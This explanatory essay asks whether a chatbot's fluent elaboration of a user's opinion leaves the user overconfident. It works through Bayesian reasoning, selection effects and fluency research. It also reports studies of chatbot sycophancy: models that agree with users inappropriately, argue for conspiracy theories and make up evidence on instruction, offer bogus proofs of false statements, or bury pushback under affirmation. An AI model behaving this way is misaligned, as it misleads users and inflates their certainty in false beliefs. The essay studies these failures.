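# Does AI's fluent elaboration of a user's views make the user overconfident?

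## The claim, and what counts as too much confidence

People often give a chatbot such as ChatGPT a rough opinion and ask for a better version. The chatbot elaborates the user's view by adding reasons, examples and structure. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to study whether this leaves people more confident than their evidence justifies, and their results so far conflict. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found that people who used an ordinary chatbot to look for a hidden number rule became more confident in their guesses but rarely found the rule. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that a chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, even though it favoured each user's side.

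Suppose a manager thinks, after a few frustrating months, that remote work lowers productivity. If a colleague asked how sure she was, she would say 60%. She asks a chatbot to develop the idea, and half a minute later she has a well-organised page about slow handovers, new staff who no longer learn by watching, and meetings that replace quick conversations in the office, with an example for each point. She recognises it all as what she had meant. If the colleague asked again, she might now say 75%.

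The worry about her runs in five steps:

1. The user supplies a view.
2. The model returns a more fluent and fuller version of it.
3. That text adds little independent evidence about whether the view is true.
4. The user becomes surer.
5. So the user's confidence now exceeds what the evidence warrants.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. We can check them by looking at what people type and what the chatbot replies, and by asking people how sure they are. Hardly anyone would dispute that chatbots write fluently. Whether users become surer of their views is much less settled, but there is reason to expect it, because readers treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) points out that generative AI lets people produce easy-to-read text with almost no effort.

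Step 5 is normative because it compares the manager's confidence with a standard. Step 3 combines a factual question with one about evidence. The factual question is whether the chatbot would have written an equally good page for someone with the opposite hunch. The other is how strong the page is as evidence, given that answer. The theory of evidence usually measures this by the likelihood ratio (how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false).

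The conclusion does not quite follow. If the manager's experience supported 75% all along and she had been too timid at 60%, the page moved her to the right level even if it taught her nothing. Or if the page reminded her of one real consideration that justified a move from 60% to 63%, only 12 points of her 15-point rise are excessive. The conclusion therefore also requires that she started near the warranted level and that her confidence rose by more than the new material on the page can justify.

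### Confidence, calibration and warrant

Confidence, which philosophers also call credence, is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy over many judgments. A forecaster who says "70%" on a hundred occasions is well calibrated if about seventy of those forecasts come true. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) describes the typical failure, in which only 60% of the opinions that people hold with 80% confidence are true.

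Calibration cannot be used to judge a single opinion. Learning whether remote work lowers productivity would not show that 60% was the wrong number for the manager to give. Her confidence has to be compared with warranted confidence, meaning the confidence that her evidence supports, given how she obtained it. Overconfidence can therefore mean confidence above the warranted level or above the rate at which such judgments prove correct.

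Dorst argues that we should often expect rational people to be miscalibrated, so a gap between confidence and accuracy does not by itself prove bad reasoning. To show bad reasoning, researchers would first have to work out how miscalibrated a rational person would be on the same questions, and then compare real people with that standard.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) makes a similar point with a model of quiz-taking. Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 questions right. The quiz is hard, and afterwards he feels that he got 2, which is his true score. He knows such feelings are unreliable, so he guesses 3.5, halfway between the two. His guess is too high even though he made no mistake in reasoning.

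### Three things under one name

Moore and Healy's main complaint was that researchers had used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. About 64% of the empirical studies they counted dealt with overestimation, which is thinking you performed better than you did. For example, a student believes he answered five questions correctly when he got three. About 5% dealt with overplacement, which is ranking yourself too high among others, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class did better. The remaining 31% dealt with overprecision, which is being too sure that your answer is right. In the usual test, people estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and give a range they are 90% sure contains it. Those ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

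The manager's error, if she has made one, is overprecision. But with a yes-or-no claim, overprecision can't be separated from overestimation. Moore and Healy's example is a quiz question on whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone too sure of "liqueur" overrates both the accuracy of his knowledge and his chance of being right, which are the same mistake here.

An experimenter could avoid this problem by asking the manager how much remote work changes output. Before the chat, she might estimate between a 15% loss and a 5% gain, and afterwards between a 12% loss and a 4% loss. The midpoint of her range has moved by only three percentage points, but the range has shrunk from twenty points to eight. If the page contained no data, that narrowing should trouble her.

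Findings about one kind of overconfidence do not carry over to another. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*) report that agreeable chatbots strengthened people's belief that they are better than average in intelligence and empathy. This is overplacement, which is not evidence that those people held any particular opinion too firmly.

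### Extreme is not the same as sure

Attitude extremity is how far a view lies from the midpoint of a scale. *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty* (DeMarree, Petty and colleagues, 2020) uses a scale from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good), on which ratings of −2 and +2 are equally extreme. Certainty is a separate judgment about whether the rating is correct. A person can be quite sure that Mexican food is "just OK" and rate it +1, while someone who rates it +3 after one good dinner can be unsure enough to drop that view after the first bad one.

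The manager's rating of remote work and her confidence in that rating can also change separately. Suppose the chatbot's page lists so many costs that she goes from thinking remote work mildly harmful (−1) to thinking it ruinous (−3), but she still says she is only about 60% sure. Or suppose the page describes a small and steady loss, so she stays at −1 but is now 85% sure. A survey that recorded only her rating would not show this increase in confidence.

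There is reason to expect this quieter kind of change. According to the research review *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), people feel more certain of a view when they believe they have more information behind it, regardless of how much they actually have. Seeing a single sentence expanded into a full page seems likely to produce that belief. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's choices moved away from their initial leanings while their confidence in those choices rose.

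Some measures don't separate the strength of a view from the person's confidence in it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had people mark their beliefs on a slider before and after reading an AI response. They distinguished a switch (the person changes sides) from a shift (the person moves toward or away from the AI's position). Measuring shifts captures changes that counting switches would miss, such as the manager's move from 60% to 75%. For factual claims, the slider ran from "certainly false" to "certainly true", so it measured confidence. For opinions, it ran from complete disagreement to complete agreement, so a move from 60 to 80 could mean that the person held a stronger view, was more confident in it, or both.

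### What the claim leaves out

A chatbot that persuades, rather than elaborates, pulls people toward its own position. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) documents replies that supported the model's preferred side whichever way the user leaned, sometimes in even-handed language that didn't state any disagreement. Two managers with opposite hunches would hold more similar views after such conversations, whereas their views would move further apart if a chatbot only elaborated on each manager's hunch and both believed it.

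The claim applies even when everything the AI says is true. Batista and Griffiths distinguish hallucination, which introduces falsehoods, from slanting replies toward the user's belief, which can do harm with true statements alone. Every sentence on the manager's page might be accurate, but the page could still mislead her if she takes reasons picked to fit her view for a fair sample of the reasons there are.

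Overrating one's own skill or understanding is a third error, and it may well accompany the others. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that people find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or only encountered a fluent one. But the manager could admit that she knows no labour economics and still be too sure about remote work. Overrating oneself can also reduce a chatbot's influence. The same paper cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to ignore AI recommendations they should have accepted.

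### Why a chatbot might take the user's side

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make it a useful assistant. Workers compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer, a second program learns to predict those preferences, and the developers adjust the assistant to produce replies that the program scores highly. If the workers prefer replies that repeat their own opinions, the assistant can learn to repeat users' opinions back to them. This habit is called sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and to agree with or supply support for whatever they seem to believe.

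The early evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found that five assistants of that time gave more positive feedback on the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. The team also tested which of 23 features predicted the preferred reply in 15,000 pairs from a human preference dataset. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred.

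Later work complicates this account. Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases from appropriate agreement in preference data. In three collections, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the preference was often strongest where the user's claim was valid. The paper also found that personalization could increase inappropriate agreement, which rose by about seven points on average across 14 models when the researchers placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question.

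Current models still favor the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models beyond the two in their experiment, including the leading consumer models of September 2026. They sent each model standard opening messages that stated which way the user leaned, and every model gave more considerations for the user's side than against it.

The remote-work case does not require sycophancy, though. The manager asked the chatbot to develop her thought, so a page in favour of it met her request. An assistant candid enough to tell her she was wrong if she asked might write the same page. If so, step 3 of the argument would still hold even if models became less sycophantic.

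### What different comparisons can show

The simplest way to test whether elaboration makes people surer is to ask how confident they are before and after a chat with the AI. If a hundred managers average 60% before the chat and 72% after it, the chatbot may not be the cause. The rise could also have come from spending several minutes on the question, putting their opinion into words, or answering the same survey item twice.

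Many experiments instead compare a chatbot that agrees with one that disagrees or stays neutral. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this design for personal conflicts. The design can show that the chatbot's manner matters, but not how much of the difference each chatbot caused. Suppose the managers with the agreeing bot end at 72% and those with the disagreeing bot at 55%. If managers left to themselves would have stayed at 60%, the agreeing bot added 12 points. If a few minutes' thought alone would have brought them to 70%, it added only 2, and the disagreeing bot accounts for the other 15 points of the gap.

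A no-AI control group, which does the same task without a model, provides the missing number. Conlon and Schwardmann's control group read the problem, stated a leaning and went straight to the decision. That gave them about three minutes less to think, which might matter, although the convergence in the chat groups was unrelated to how long people chatted. Rathje and colleagues' control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats, according to Hedrih (2026), *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. This controls for the experience of chatting with a machine, but it doesn't show what people would have come to believe about gun control by thinking it over alone. For the manager, the most informative control would probably be a colleague with the same hunch who writes out the page herself.

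The experimenters' instructions to the chatbot also matter. Experimenters who tell it to validate everything are testing what a model can be made to do to people. To test what ordinary users encounter, they need a default model with no added instruction to agree or disagree.

Even if confidence rose more with AI than in a no-AI control, an experiment would need questions with known answers to show whether the rise was too large. On such questions, Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and also raised confidence, so at least part of the increase in confidence may have been justified. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, which had one right answer, only 5.9% of the people who used the default chatbot found it. The manager has no known answer about remote work to check against, so whether her extra 15 points were too many depends on how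 strong the page was as evidence.

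## When a better argument for one's own view is evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising confidence in light of new evidence, gives a way to work out how many points the manager's page was worth. The rule is simplest with odds. Confidence of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and new evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio:

*odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)*

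The manager's evidence is that the chatbot wrote a persuasive page when she asked it to develop her view. Suppose it would do so 95% of the time if remote work does lower productivity, and 90% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. This raises her odds from 1.5 to 1.58 and her confidence from 60% to 61%.

Suppose instead that she reads the page as the verdict of an independent expert, who would side with her 80% of the time if she is right and 20% of the time if she is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so her odds rise to 6 and her confidence to 86%. The page is the same in both cases, so the 25-point difference comes entirely from her assumption about how it was produced.

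Her actual rise from 60% to 75% implies a likelihood ratio of 2, which would be justified if the chatbot were twice as likely to write such a page when her view is true as when it is false. If she asks for three versions of the page and counts each one as a new expert, she ends up 99% sure, even though the second and third versions add almost no evidence to the first.

### What a failure would have meant

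In the same example, the chatbot fails to write a persuasive page 5% of the time if the view is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A failure would therefore halve the manager's odds, lowering her confidence from 60% to 43%. An essay on the site Read the Sequences calls the general law conservation of expected evidence. It says that the confidence a person can expect to have, on average, after seeing the evidence must equal her current confidence. Here the manager has a 93% chance of ending at 61% and a 7% chance of ending at 43%, which averages out to 60%.

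This law limits how much a page can raise her confidence. If she starts at 60% and thinks there is a 93% chance of getting a good page, her confidence after getting it can't exceed 0.60 ÷ 0.93, or about 65%, even if she thinks a failure would prove her wrong. To end at 75%, she must have thought beforehand that the chatbot had at least a one-in-five chance of failing. Few people who use a chatbot every day would think it that likely to fail when asked to develop an idea. The limit is higher if the page contains something she did not expect, because then what she got was less probable than "a good page".

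Before chatbots, a person who tried to write up a false view would often run out of material, which was a useful warning. A capable model seldom runs out, so the user loses that warning, and a successful write-up is much less evidence that the view is true than it used to be.

When a model does object, the user may not notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) placed false statements inside ordinary requests, such as a student asking for study resources or a professor asking for papers on the topic. Across seven models and five languages, 65.3% of the replies pushed back in some way. But 29.4% of the replies mixed pushback with affirmation, usually with the affirmation first, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 60.1%. The paper's 300-person study suggested that such ambiguous replies may leave misconceptions in place.

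Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, modelled listeners who know that a speaker is trying to persuade them. These listeners expect the speaker to use the strongest evidence available, so a weak argument for a claim suggests that there was nothing better and can lower their confidence in the claim. The model predicts no such effect when listeners don't expect the speaker to be persuading them. If the manager knows the chatbot was building the strongest case it could, and the best thing on her page is an anecdote about one late handover, she should probably be less sure of her view than she was before the conversation.

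### How readily models argue for false views

The 95% and 90% above are invented, but an experiment on conspiracy theories provides real figures. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had almost 4,000 Americans each name a theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and recorded how often it complied. Their fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the model was usually being asked to defend a false claim when told to argue for a theory, and a true one when told to argue against it.

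*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can judge an argument itself. Students answered thirty hard questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was right. The figures below come from conversations in which the model disagreed with the student.

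| Observation | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o argues the side requested | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 60% |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately, argues the side requested | 99.5% | 85.2% | 1.17 | 64% |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately, does not argue it | 0.5% | 14.8% | 0.03 | 5% |
| A student who was unsure accepts the model's answer | 76% | 82% | 0.93 | 58% |
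| A student who was confident accepts the model's answer | 84% | 57% | 1.47 | 69% |

The ordinary GPT-4o argued for nearly anything, so the fact that it made a case for a claim was almost no evidence that the claim was true. Instructing it to be accurate made its compliance slightly informative and its rare failures very informative. When Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for the conspiracy theories, and allowed them to make up evidence, three of them complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, but GPT-5.2 complied in only 21.4%. If GPT-5.2 nearly always argues for a true claim on request, its compliance would have a likelihood ratio of almost 5. But conspiracy theories are an extreme case. There is no reason to expect a model that refuses to argue for chemtrails to refuse on remote work, where an honest writer could fill a page for either side.

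The students' own judgment helped only where they already knew something. True answers persuaded them more often than false ones on the questions they were most confident about, but not on those they were least sure of, where the small difference in favour of false answers could easily be chance. In the first experiment, the conversations about those uncertain questions raised average confidence from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. These students heard arguments against their first answer. Arguments for it would presumably meet less resistance, though Jones and colleagues did not test that on the uncertain questions.

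### How the reasons were chosen

Someone might object that the manager's page contains reasons, and that a reason is good or bad no matter who asked for it. A coin example shows what this objection misses. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a coin that is equally likely to be biased two-to-one toward heads or toward tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

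The answer depends on why the speaker mentioned those flips. If he picked three flips before looking and would have reported them either way, each head doubles the odds and the answer is 89%. If he listed every head, then the other seven flips were tails and the answer is 6%. If he had promised to name three heads whenever he could find them, he would succeed 99.7% of the time with a heads-biased coin and 70% of the time with a tails-biased one, so the answer is 59%. If he had a hundred flips to choose from, he could almost always find three heads with either coin, so we would learn almost nothing from his report.

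The manager's chatbot was in roughly the same position as the man with a hundred flips. Offices have so many handovers, meetings and new recruits that a writer who knows the subject can find several real drawbacks to remote work, and several real benefits. So we should expect five sound reasons on one side whether or not remote work lowers output on balance.

Costello and colleagues found that a selection of true claims can move people toward false beliefs. GPT-4o's claims were mostly accurate even when it was promoting a conspiracy theory. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, just 5.9% of its claims for the theories were plainly false, but belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. The instruction reduced the effect, since belief rose by 11.9 points without it.

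The manager shouldn't ignore everything on the page just because the chatbot selected it. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to throw out any argument one dislikes. A true fact about handovers should still count for something, but she should weigh it against what an equally determined search for the other side would have found, which the page doesn't show her.

### When elaboration does warrant more confidence

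A better argument is most clearly evidence when it contains a new fact. Suppose the page mentions that a company similar to hers measured output before and after going remote and found a 12% fall. If she checks this and it's true, she has learned something about the world. The fact deserves less weight than if she had come across it by accident, since the chatbot was looking for facts that supported her view. But it deserves more weight than the chatbot's general tendency to agree, because the chatbot could have agreed with her even if no company had found such a fall.

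Elaboration can also show her what follows from things she already knew. Suppose she knows that new staff learn mainly by sitting next to experienced colleagues, that a third of her team joined this year, and that none of the newcomers has come to the office, but she has never put these facts together. If the AI combines them and points out that a third of her team is missing its main form of training, it seems reasonable for her to become more confident in her view, even though she has observed nothing new.

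The usual version of Bayesian theory has trouble with this because it treats a rational person as logically omniscient, meaning that she already sees every logical consequence of her beliefs, so an argument can't teach her anything. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber showed how to relax that requirement without making a person's beliefs incoherent. On this approach, a person can be unsure whether certain facts support her hypothesis, discover that they do, and update on that discovery. Garber was trying to explain how evidence scientists have long known about can still confirm a theory. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, replies that no approach of this type can solve that problem and that ordinary Bayesian theory can deal with it. Their dispute is over how to represent such cases, and it gives the manager no reason to ignore a sound inference that she had overlooked.

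But the inference has to be sound, and she has to be able to tell that it is. Mathematics is the clearest test case, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on the motives of the person or machine that wrote it. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) turned each of 501 competition problems into a plausible but false statement and asked eleven models to prove it. GPT-5 did best and still offered a proof 28.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.1%. On the proof problems, GPT-5 offered proofs of 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. Spurious proofs were more common on the harder problems, where a user is also less able to spot the error.

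Even so, a proof from a model like GPT-5 would be much better evidence than the manager's page. If GPT-5 attempts a proof of nearly every true statement and of 28.5% of false ones, getting a proof has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 before anyone checks it. Checking can raise the ratio much further. A complete proof also establishes that the statement is true, whereas the point about untrained newcomers could be outweighed by something else. Remote work might spare people enough commuting time and office noise to make up for the lost training, and a sound argument could show that too.

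How the user asks can matter as much as the subject. Qwen3-4B, a small model in the BrokenMath tests, offered proofs of 55.5% of the false statements when the request presented them as true. When Petrov and colleagues asked it to disprove the same statements, it succeeded in the vast majority of cases. Most models in *Pushback in a Haystack* likewise objected to false statements more often when the user asked whether they were true than when the user took them for granted.

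The manager could have asked the chatbot whether remote work raises or lowers productivity, without revealing her hunch. Suppose it would answer "lowers" 70% of the time if remote work does lower productivity and 35% of the time if it doesn't. That answer would have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would exactly justify her move from 60% to 75%. Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* explains the difference by comparing two people who write about which of two boxes holds a diamond. One studies the boxes and then writes a conclusion that depends on how they look. The other takes money from one of the owners, writes that owner's conclusion, and then looks for arguments to put above it, so the conclusion is evidence only of who paid more.

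A neutral question helps only if the chatbot could have given the opposite answer and she would have accepted it. If the chatbot's memory includes her complaints about remote work from last week, they reveal the answer she has in mind even when her question doesn't. And if she would have kept asking until she got the answer she wanted, the final answer is weak evidence, however neutral each question was.

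### Doubting one's own reading

Suppose the manager learns that chatbots will write a good page for either side. This is like learning that a red light is shining on a wall that looks red. The wall would look red whatever its color, so its appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red. She can account for this by setting the page's likelihood ratio close to 1.

It is harder to know what to do if she learns that people who read such pages tend to judge them badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her data make this 99% likely. Then she notices she is so high that thin air may be impairing her thinking, and she knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude is higher-order evidence because it concerns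 how well she is reasoning and doesn't bear directly on the fuel.

Many philosophers say Aisha should become much less sure that she will reach Hawaii. Others say her gauges and maps still support what they supported before. Some of these, called steadfasters, think she should dismiss the worry altogether. Level-splitters recommend an odd combination, in which she stays confident about the fuel but doubts that her evidence supports that confidence.

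If warned about chatbots, the manager will probably reply that in her case the arguments really are good. Those who want Aisha to lower her confidence would compare this to Aisha redoing the sum in her head, getting the same answer, and concluding that the thin air hasn't affected her. On their view, the manager needs a check that doesn't depend on her own impression of the page. A steadfaster would let her rely on the arguments if they do support her view. But even a reader with perfect judgment should become only slightly more confident after reading a page that the chatbot would have written whether or not the view was right.

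### How agreement can produce certainty without knowledge

Batista and Griffiths worked out what happens when a user treats examples made to suit her view as a sample of the world. Their imaginary user reasons perfectly and has no wish to be proved right. She sees some initial data, adjusts her confidence in several hypotheses, and tells the chatbot one of them. The chatbot replies with new data, she updates by Bayes' rule, and the process repeats.

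An unbiased chatbot passes on data from the world regardless of the user's hypothesis. Over many rounds, she becomes confident in whichever hypothesis best predicts those data, which is the true one if she was considering it. A sycophantic chatbot generates data as if her hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this, so she updates on the data as if they came from the world.

The paper proves that, averaged over many such users, confidence in each hypothesis does not change. If *d₀* is the initial data and *d₁* the chatbot's reply, the average of *p(h | d₀, d₁)* equals *p(h | d₀)*. When a user updates on *d₁* by Bayes' rule, she divides by the probability she gave to seeing *d₁*, which is a sum over all her hypotheses weighted by her confidence in each. The chatbot produces *d₁* with exactly that probability, because users pick the hypotheses they share in proportion to their confidence in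 them. The two probabilities therefore cancel in the average, leaving the original confidence.

Suppose a hundred managers are each 60% confident that remote work lowers productivity and 40% confident that it raises it. Sixty of them tell the chatbot "lowers" and forty tell it "raises". The chatbot gives each manager one piece of data, which fits her stated view 80% of the time. Of the sixty, 48 get data that point to "lowers", and so do 8 of the forty. These 56 managers apply a likelihood ratio of 4 and become 86% confident that remote work lowers productivity. The other 44 get data that point to "raises", and their confidence drops to 27%. The average is still 60%, but every manager's confidence has changed substantially because of data that didn't depend on whether remote work actually lowers productivity.

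After ten rounds, a manager who says "lowers" every time can expect eight pieces of data for her view and two against, which makes her more than 99.9% sure. If remote work actually raises productivity, she has become almost certain of something false even though her reasoning is flawless.

The two results rest on slightly different assumptions. In the proof about averages, the user picks a fresh hypothesis each round from her current beliefs, as simulated users also do in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). In the argument about the individual, she keeps the same hypothesis throughout. Either way, about sixty of the hundred managers end up nearly certain of "lowers" and about forty nearly certain of "raises". A manager who picks afresh is more likely to name whatever the last piece of data favoured, so before long she names the same view nearly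 every time. She may, however, end up certain of a different view from the one she started with.

How she picks which view to state matters more. Real people usually state the view they think more likely, rather than stating a view 60% of the time because they are 60% confident in it. If all hundred managers do that, they all say "lowers", eighty of them get data in favour, and the average belief rises from 60% to 74% in a single round. Individuals still become too sure without the rather artificial assumption that people state views in proportion to their confidence, but the finding that average belief stays put depends on it.

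The theory also requires the user to misjudge where the data come from, because a user who knew how the chatbot chose its examples would give them no weight. The theory treats the chatbot's reply as a draw from a probability distribution, which fits a list of examples better than an argument whose steps the user can check.

### The number puzzle

To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it. They proposed other triples, he told them whether each one fitted, and they announced the rule when they thought they had it. The rule was "increasing numbers". According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of the 29 participants got it right on their first announcement, although 21 found it eventually.

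*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) attributes the difficulty to a positive test strategy, which means testing a guess with examples that should fit it. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" tries 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and hears "yes" both times. These answers are true, but they can't distinguish her guess from the broader rule. She would have learned more by trying 1-2-3, which doesn't fit her guess.

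Positive testing can be a sensible strategy. If the hidden rule had been narrower than her guess, such as "even numbers below ten", 8-10-12 would have gotten a "no" and shown her that she was wrong. The strategy misleads people when the rule is broader than their guess, because every example that fits the guess then also fits the rule.

In the new version, a chatbot chose the examples. The rule was "all three numbers must be even", and 557 people recruited online each went through three rounds with GPT-5.1. The first triple was always 2-4-6. After each triple the participant stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, so the chatbot supplied just two new triples before the final rating. The researchers varied how it chose them:

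| Triples shown | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chosen by the default model | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise the participant's thinking but was not told which triples to show, and 11.8% of that group found the rule.

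People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as those with the default model, a gap of 23.6 percentage points (95% CI 13.2 to 34.0). This is the paper's strongest result on discovery, although the comparison was exploratory. Random triples may have worked better than deliberately awkward ones because they ruled out several wrong guesses at once. If someone guesses "going up by two", the awkward triple 2-8-14 rules that out but still fits "going up by equal steps", while a jumble of even numbers fits neither.

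The default-model and random-triples groups differ by 62 points in confidence, almost entirely because confidence fell in the random group, whose members had just seen their guesses fail. Confidence rose only 5.4 points with the default model, and some of that rise might come simply from answering the question three times, since no group rated its guess again without seeing new triples. The default model's larger effect was that people kept confidence they would have lost if they had seen a fair sample of the rule. This is perhaps the more important finding for the worry about elaboration, because a user can end up far too sure even if her confidence barely changes during the conversation.

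Several of the other comparisons are weak. Triples that fitted people's guesses led to fewer discoveries than triples that broke them, but the difference could be chance (p = .143). The default model also led to fewer discoveries than the guess-breaking triples, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = .043). Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default model behaved like a chatbot instructed to confirm, citing equivalence tests. Those tests would have accepted a difference in discovery rates of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's rate.

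A larger share of people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose triples fitted their guesses. Perhaps the random triples frustrated people and the most confused ones left. The dropouts can't explain the main confidence result, though. If everyone who left the random group had reported no change, the average fall would still have been about 48 points.

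The puzzle is very different from the manager's question. It took about five minutes, nobody cared about the answer, and participants had no reason to hold a view about even numbers beforehand. Batista and Griffiths point out that political and social beliefs may be harder to shift because people hold them more firmly, or easier because developers train models to avoid giving offence on such subjects. The puzzle also left the chatbot little room to be eloquent, since it mainly offered two sets of three numbers, whereas the manager got a page of good prose.

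## Fluency: taking what reads easily for what is true

The chatbot gave the manager five drawbacks of remote work in good prose. If it had given her the same five in clumsy, misspelt fragments, she ought to have ended up about as confident, because the reasons would be identical, but she might not have. Psychologists have found that people believe a claim more readily when they can take it in easily. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, define processing fluency as the felt ease of taking something in.

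Perceptual fluency depends on how something looks or sounds. In *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) list sharp contrast, readable handwriting, clear audio and a familiar accent among its causes. Linguistic fluency depends on wording, and common words, regular spelling or rhyme can increase it. Conceptual fluency depends on meaning, so "trail" is easier to take in after "The hikers got lost when they lost the" than after "He helped the company build a new".

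People also judge by how easily examples come to mind. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and other psychologists asked people to remember either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that there weren't many. When a chatbot immediately lists ten drawbacks of remote work, the manager doesn't have to search for them herself, so she may miss a sign that her case is weaker than she thought.

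People notice that something feels easy, but they are bad at telling why. In an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams, which Reber and Unkelbach describe, people read real words, easy made-up words such as HENSION and awkward ones such as STOFWUS. Later they had to say which items on a new list they had already seen. They made the most false identifications with easy made-up words, even though real words were easier to read. People expect to read real words easily, but they didn't expect HENSION to be easy, and they explained the ease by assuming they had seen it before. When people judge whether a statement is true, or whether they have understood a lecture, they can take the same feeling as a sign that the answer is yes.

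### Repetition, colour and rhyme

The best-established result is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues had people rate the truth of forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", on a seven-point scale. In a later session the same people rated twenty of those statements again, mixed with twenty new ones, and gave the repeated statements higher ratings. Many laboratories have reproduced the effect.

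Knowing that a source is unreliable doesn't fully protect people. Begg and colleagues (1992) told participants that everything one voice said was true and everything another voice said was false. Afterwards, participants were still more likely to believe the "false" statements than statements they had never heard. The statements felt familiar, but participants had forgotten which voice said them. The manager may give the chatbot's page little weight today because she knows it wrote the page at her request. In a month she may remember only having read somewhere that remote work slows handovers.

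Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether being easy to read could make a statement seem true without repetition. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easier to read than the green, yellow or light blue used for the others. The students judged the easier-to-read statements true more often.

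The effect of colour in Reber and Schwarz's experiment was 0.13 standard deviations, much smaller than the 0.49 that a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found for repetition. If managers' confidence about remote work had a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect the size of colour's would raise average confidence by less than 3 points, and one the size of repetition's by about 10. Both figures may be too high for the manager, since she has an opinion about remote work and most of the students presumably had none about Osorno.

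Rhyme seems to make a larger difference, though the reason is less certain. In *The Keats heuristic* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 1999), 60 students rated the accuracy of 30 unfamiliar sayings on a nine-point scale. Some sayings were in their original form ("Woes unite foes") and some had a synonym that spoiled the rhyme ("Woes unite enemies"). The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two kinds of altered version averaged 5.15 and 5.33. All 60 students denied that rhyming sayings are more accurate. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the same researchers found that the advantage shrank when they warned people to separate a saying's poetry from its meaning.

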